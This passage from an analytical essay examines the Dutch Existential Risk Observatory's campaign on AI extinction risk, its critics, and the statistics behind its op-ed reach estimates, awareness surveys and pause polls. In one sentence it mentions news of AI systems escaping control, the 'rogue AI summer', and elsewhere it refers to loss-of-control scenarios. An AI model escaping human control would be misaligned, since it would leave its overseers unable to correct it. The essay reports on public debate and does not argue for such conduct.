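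Meindertsma was one of the initiators. He gave existential risk more space in his first version, but the group moved the emphasis to prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. Existential risk remained a lesser point. Even so, Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and civil rights, refused to sign because they objected to the idea of existential risk.

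The compromise attracted prominent signatories, but it makes their signatures poor evidence of concern about extinction, since someone who signed because of disinformation may have thought the rest was nonsense. The petition does show that Meindertsma expected many prominent people to balk at the extinction argument in June 2023, after months of publicity and only two weeks after the international statement on extinction.

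### The distraction argument

Meindertsma told this story to the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, which published a long critical article about the x-risk movement on 30 November 2023. The article, *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose") by Colin van Heezik (2023), described a well-funded lobby that had won over the British government and was gaining influence in Washington.

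His main Dutch critic was Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe argued that talk of extinction shifts attention from existing risks to possible future ones, which he said suits technology companies because it helps them prevent regulation. He attributed the subject's popularity mainly to opportunism, saying that donors put millions into think tanks and tempt students at top universities with prizes and scholarships.

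Dobbe also objected to the proposed remedy, alignment research, which tries to build safety into the AI system. He thought safety depended on how people use a technology and in what setting. He said there is no safe atomic bomb, and not even a safe hammer. In his view, engineers who study system safety already know this, and the x-risk movement pushes their knowledge aside. He wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study all the risks of AI, and called the alternative "safety washing", a show of concern that leaves companies free to carry on.

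The article's best evidence concerns Britain and OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, endorsed the statement on extinction and in the same speech promised not to rush to regulate. Sam Altman of OpenAI talked to politicians about the dangers of AI while his company successfully lobbied the European Union to keep ChatGPT out of the category with the strictest rules.

Meindertsma replied that people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers. He himself worried most about criminals using AI to hack the systems that deliver food and keep the economy running, which would not take a superintelligence. When Dobbe and other critics said there was no scientific evidence for the high estimates of extinction risk, Meindertsma answered that the scenarios were imaginable and serious enough to justify research and precaution anyway. That justifies research, but a ban on training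 better models is expensive and needs some argument that the risk is more than imaginable.

The charge of helping companies escape regulation does not fit the Existential Risk Observatory's demands. The pause that Barten and Meindertsma had proposed in TIME four months earlier would have burdened OpenAI more than anything it was lobbying against in Brussels. In 2025 Barten was still arguing for a binding international treaty, in the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*. The charge is stronger against the earlier Dutch op-eds' call for research, since companies can welcome public research on AI safety without changing what they do.

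The organisation also cannot control what politicians do with its argument. In the same TIME article, Barten and Meindertsma presented Sunak as a leader who had recognised the risk, and mentioned the £100 million he was spending on safety research. Sunak later adopted their concern but not the regulation they wanted, which is very close to what Dobbe feared.

The Dutch evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. The petition is a counterexample, because an extinction campaigner helped collect signatures for action on prejudice and privacy. In parliament, most of the motions in the debate of 28 March 2023 dealt with discrimination, transparency and supervision. A week later, MPs rejected five of them, including one for compulsory safeguards against discrimination, but unanimously passed the vague motion on safety research. However, the state secretary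 had advised against those five mostly because European rules or existing plans would address the same issues, and extinction did not come up.

Van Heezik was right that Jaan Tallinn helped fund the organisation. He connected this to Tallinn's stake in Anthropic, which was trying to compete with OpenAI on safety and might therefore benefit from public concern about it. He added that such funding did not prove a conspiracy of billionaires, who were competing with one another. Barten's organisation was already publishing op-eds before it received Tallinn's grant, which also weakens any suggestion that the money shaped its message. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would also have stopped Anthropic from training better models.

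The article was careless about the people involved. It called Tallinn, who is Estonian, a Finn, and one sentence reads as if he had co-founded the Existential Risk Observatory. It described Barten as a student who had announced his x-risk club on a platform for effective altruists. His biography in that announcement described an earlier career in engineering and business, and the OECD's AI policy site introduces him as a data scientist. Neither mentions current studies. The mistake matters because the article had just described rich donors luring students into the field, and calling Barten a student made him look like one of those students.

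### From 2024 to 2026

Politicians gradually became more explicit about loss of control. In *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* of 22 April 2024, Six Dijkstra (2024) and his co-signatories asked the government to map out how AI developments could affect Dutch society and democracy. They listed cyber sabotage, mass surveillance, disinformation and the risk that people lose control of advanced autonomous systems. Dekker-Abdulaziz had left out that last risk a year earlier.

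The newspapers treated AI extinction risk as an open question. On 27 December 2024, NRC asked in a headline whether AI was a tasteless "stamppot" (the Dutch dish of mashed potatoes and vegetables) or an existential danger, and gave its opinion page to ten contributors (van Est, Icke and colleagues, 2024, *AI*). NRC published another article on AI on 25 April 2025, which Bio Based Press counts as part of the same series as the 2023 articles.

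Extinction did not become the main subject, though. In *Terwijl het Westen zich zorgen maakt over AI*, published in NRC on 12 January 2026, the science journalist Bennie Mols (2026) concluded that the debate of 2025 had mostly been about the dominance of American technology companies, the rise of China and Europe's fear of falling behind. He did not list existential risk, although he knew the subject as one of the ten contributors to the 2024 page. De Groene remained sceptical of the companies' ambitions. In December 2025, Grosfeld (2025), in *Alwetende AI* ("Omniscient AI"), compared the pursuit of AGI to a religious quest in which technology pioneers try to create God as a machine that solves every problem and makes people immortal.

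In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, the MP Laurens Dassen called the Dutch public debate on AI inadequate. He complained that politicians treated AI as just another promising innovation, with hardly any concrete proposals to stimulate or regulate it. He was writing about AI in general, so his complaint would stand even if newspapers had covered extinction risk well.

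## How the organisation measures its effect

The organisation's first measure is its count of newspaper articles, which doesn't show what readers think afterwards. In January 2022 it also made a rough estimate of its reach, starting from the 1.2 million readers that De Telegraaf and Het Parool claimed, or 12% of Dutch people aged 20 to 65. It said that 15 to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed, and that about half of these changes last.

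The Observatory did not multiply the numbers out. They imply that 180,000 to 240,000 people changed their minds after two opinion articles by an unknown foundation, and that 90,000 to 120,000 of them, about one in every hundred Dutch people of that age, kept the new opinion.

The figure is so high because it assumes that everyone who reads the newspaper reads the op-ed. If one reader in ten did, the estimate would fall to between 9,000 and 12,000 lasting changes, and if one in fifty did, to about 2,000. Nobody measured the real share, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

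### Where the percentages come from

The percentages closely match the results in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and gave each person one of five real op-eds or nothing to read. Everyone answered the same policy questions immediately afterwards and again after 10 and 30 days. Reading an op-ed raised agreement with its argument by 10 to 20 percentage points. In an article for the Cato Institute, the researchers reported that about half of the effect remained after a month. An op-ed about veterans, for example, moved opinion by 28 points at first and by 14 a month later.

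The experiment randomly assigned participants to read one of the op-eds or none, so the op-eds almost certainly caused the difference. But participants were paid to read them, whereas newspaper readers can skip an op-ed. Coppock and colleagues note that newspapers' effects have looked weak outside such surveys. When other researchers sent free newspapers to randomly chosen people in Virginia, they found little change in political knowledge or in opinions about events, although support for the Democratic candidate for governor rose. Another team found large effects of news articles in the laboratory, but in the field only one of 17 measures changed significantly.

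Coppock and colleagues also avoided the organisation's mistake. They estimated that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 per changed mind. According to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a Yale press release, they based this estimate on the number of people likely to read the piece.

The percentages also may not apply to op-eds about extinction. The five op-eds argued for libertarian policies such as a flat tax, and the result was a change in the share of people who agreed. A Dutch reader in 2021 would have had to take a new danger seriously, which may be harder or easier than changing one's mind about tax. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* points out that how long such effects last also varies between experiments.

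Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with people in politics, journalism and other influential professions, and the op-eds persuaded them too, though somewhat less. This result is more favourable to the organisation than the reach estimate. If leading figures do most of the informing, as the organisation had come to believe, convincing one columnist could matter more than convincing thousands of other readers.

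### Testing news items on readers

The organisation then began to collect its own data, starting with a study by Alexia Georgiadis, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, which it summarised online in March 2023. Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video about extinction by AI, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and articles from Vox, Salon and The Washington Post.

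Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. Georgiadis counted someone's awareness as increased if they added AI to the list or moved it up. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that awareness increased by this measure in 26 to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. The average probability estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

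The 40% figure is less impressive than it seems, because someone who has just watched a video about extinction by AI can list "AI" as a possible cause without necessarily believing it. Only about one in ten participants had named AI beforehand, so roughly half must still have left it off the list after watching.

For the second study, in April 2023, the organisation tested seven newer items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. The items included two TIME articles, one by Barten and Yampolskiy and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist who wanted AI development shut down. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

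| Item | Participants with increased awareness | Rise in estimated probability of extinction by AI (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, article | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, video with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, video with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
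| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

The organisation concluded that items from trusted media work better. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But trust in the outlet is clearly not the whole explanation. The organisation's own article appeared in TIME and tied for last place for the rise in probability, far behind Yudkowsky's article in the same magazine, while the Fox video did about as well as The Economist. Each group also had only 50 people, so each percentage in the awareness column has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and most of the ranking could be due to chance.

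Neither study had a control group. Some participants may have changed their answers because they noticed what the researchers were looking for, or simply because they had thought about the question for longer. A more serious problem is that participants answered the second set of questions right after the item, so the studies show that people often give different answers a few minutes after finishing it, but not whether the change lasts even a week. The organisation acknowledged this and relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. Coppock and colleagues measured persistence by questioning the same people again a month later, and the organisation could have done the same on Prolific.

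### The awareness surveys

The organisation also uses the question about extinction events to measure how many people think of AI without a prompt. It first did this with the answers people gave before they read anything, and it has repeated the question ever since. In each survey, about 300 American adults from Prolific list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The organisation counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware, but not those who only say "technology".

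The latest result, from summer 2026, appears in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published by the end of August. The ranges below cover only sampling error and should contain the true change in about 19 of 20 comparisons.

| Survey | Aware | Change since previous survey (points) | 95% range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
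| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3 to 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3 to 17 |

The rise over the whole period is far too large to be due to chance. The last increase is probably also real, though it may have been as small as 3 points.

The further claim in the latest post's headline, that "the curve is steepening", is much less certain. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that, if the last survey took place in August. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a 95% range from about −0.3 to 1.9, so the rise may not have accelerated. Both rates also depend on the December survey. If its result was low by chance, the first rate is too low and the second too high.

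Barten was more careful in the text than in the headline. He called the acceleration more speculative than the rise itself because there were so few surveys. He also described the method as rough, since some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, and said the 34% was not very meaningful on its own. (The organisation was less careful in 2023, when it described the increase from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%. The correct figure is 78%.)

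### How much "aware" means

Besides sampling error, the surveys may have unrepresentative samples. A reader of the 2023 studies warned that Prolific's participants are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The organisation does not mention correcting for this in its posts.

The level may depend heavily on the survey method. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific almost the same question in the summer of 2024. It weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, vote and other characteristics, and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure for Britain was 19%, according to PauseAI, which lists it beside the American 15% of April 2024. Both surveys used the same platform,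 probably a few months apart. Weighting may explain part of the gap, and Rethink Priorities did not include computers in its definition of AI. Whatever the reason, a statement like "34% of the US public" claims more than the method can support. The trend is more reliable than the level, as long as the kind of person who signs up to Prolific stays roughly the same.

Readers also questioned whether the measure captures awareness. One of them commented under *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory's post on the December 2025 survey, that people may know the argument about AI but consider other risks more likely. Barten doubted that this mattered much, because very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The British data suggest otherwise, since about nine in ten participants filled all three places, most often with climate change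 (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%). A participant who knew the argument about AI could have given those three answers and been counted as unaware.

The share of people who name AI can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, as memories of COVID-19 fade, fewer people may list pandemics, which leaves more room for AI. Voters of the right-wing party Reform named AI most often, and Rethink Priorities suspected this might be because they named climate change less often. The question measures how readily people think of AI as a cause of extinction, which is narrower than awareness in the ordinary sense.

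Polls with different wording also show the upward trend, at least in its early phase. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* reports YouGov polling that let Britons choose up to three causes of extinction from a list. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in mid-2023, and no other cause gained. But people were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetime, so they had apparently changed their minds only about its possible causes.

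### Support for a pause

In the April 2023 study, the Observatory also asked whether the US government should halt the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 if the labs did not soon pause voluntarily. PauseAI reports that support for a government-mandated pause in the United States later rose from 56% to 66% in the Observatory's surveys.

It is misleading to describe the 56% as support, because in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium and Government Intervention* it is the share who answered either "yes" or "maybe". Only 22% answered "yes". After participants had read or watched one of the news items, "yes" rose to 35% and the combined figure to 69%. If the organisation calculated the later 66% in the same way, that figure also includes many undecided people, whom a campaign might persuade but who should not be counted as supporters.

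Other pollsters have found much more outright approval. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Such large differences between polls on similar proposals suggest that many people have no firm opinion yet and that the results depend a good deal on the wording and answer options. In his post on the December 2025 survey, Otto thought majority support was still unlikely for rules aimed specifically at extinction, as opposed to, for example, job losses.

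### Do extinction messages move people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than existential risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

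Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something outside their experience. The researchers add that around 60% of people say in polls that they worry about losing control of AI, but three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement. Very few people search the web for "AI extinction".

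The test is fairer than most because it forced people to choose between themes, as a campaign must. But a theme that ranks last can still have an effect. Participants also judged short messages, whereas an op-ed has room to make an argument. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said they became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% said they became more supportive of federal regulation.

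The rising awareness figures do not refute Trippenbach and colleagues, because a person can list AI as an extinction risk and never call a politician about it. This matters more for the organisation's theory of change, in which readers press their governments, than for its work with MPs and journalists. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. A small group can at least arrange to meet some of those people.

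There is also some evidence against Roel Dobbe's objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) concluded that it does not.

An event at Harvard produced a more favourable result for extinction messages. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk he answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and then from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered a question about how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continue largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a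 Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of one step, since participants chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, about as much as after a single news item in the organisation's first study. Most participants (61%) did not change their answer. The shift was largest among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

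That pattern is encouraging for an organisation that writes for general readers. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they answered the second survey before the speaker had left. Soares was also a co-author of the study. As with the organisation's own tests, nobody surveyed the audience again later.

### The organisation's own contribution

None of these studies isolates what the Existential Risk Observatory contributed. Its experiments measure how people respond to a news item, and six of the seven items in the 2023 test came from others. Its surveys measure what Americans think, but not why. Barten attributes the latest increase in awareness to faster progress in AI and to what he calls the "rogue AI summer", a run of news about AI systems escaping control, and he does not mention his op-eds. In 2023 the organisation attributed the first rise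 to publicity around ChatGPT. American awareness kept rising after the organisation's last known international op-ed, in May 2025.

Besides the Dutch motion and debate, Barten has cited about 35 media pieces in six countries, not counting those in TIME. Those are respectable numbers for such a small group, but they measure its effort and access to editors rather than its effect.

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of a newspaper. Foos and Bischof could do so in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* because people in Merseyside have boycotted The Sun, a tabloid hostile to the European Union, since the Hillsborough football disaster. They used three decades of polls to compare how attitudes to the EU changed there and in places where people kept buying the paper.

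Comparing countries gives only a crude test of the media work's effect. In its first surveys, the organisation found that 11% of Dutch participants named AI, compared with 7% of Americans. It had already placed several op-eds in Dutch newspapers, but the 4-point gap is within sampling error. Later it found 19% in both the Netherlands and Britain. If years of Dutch op-eds and debates had made a large difference, the Dutch figure might have been higher, although Britain had its own reasons to think about AI, including the 2023 summit.

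The surveys could not reliably detect a small difference. Even if the most generous version of the reach estimate were true, and the first two op-eds had changed the minds of one Dutch person in a hundred, the organisation would have needed two surveys of nearly 15,000 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 11%. It could more easily give its own op-eds to a random half of a few thousand participants and question everyone again after a month. That would measure how many readers an article convinces, but not how many people read it in the newspaper.
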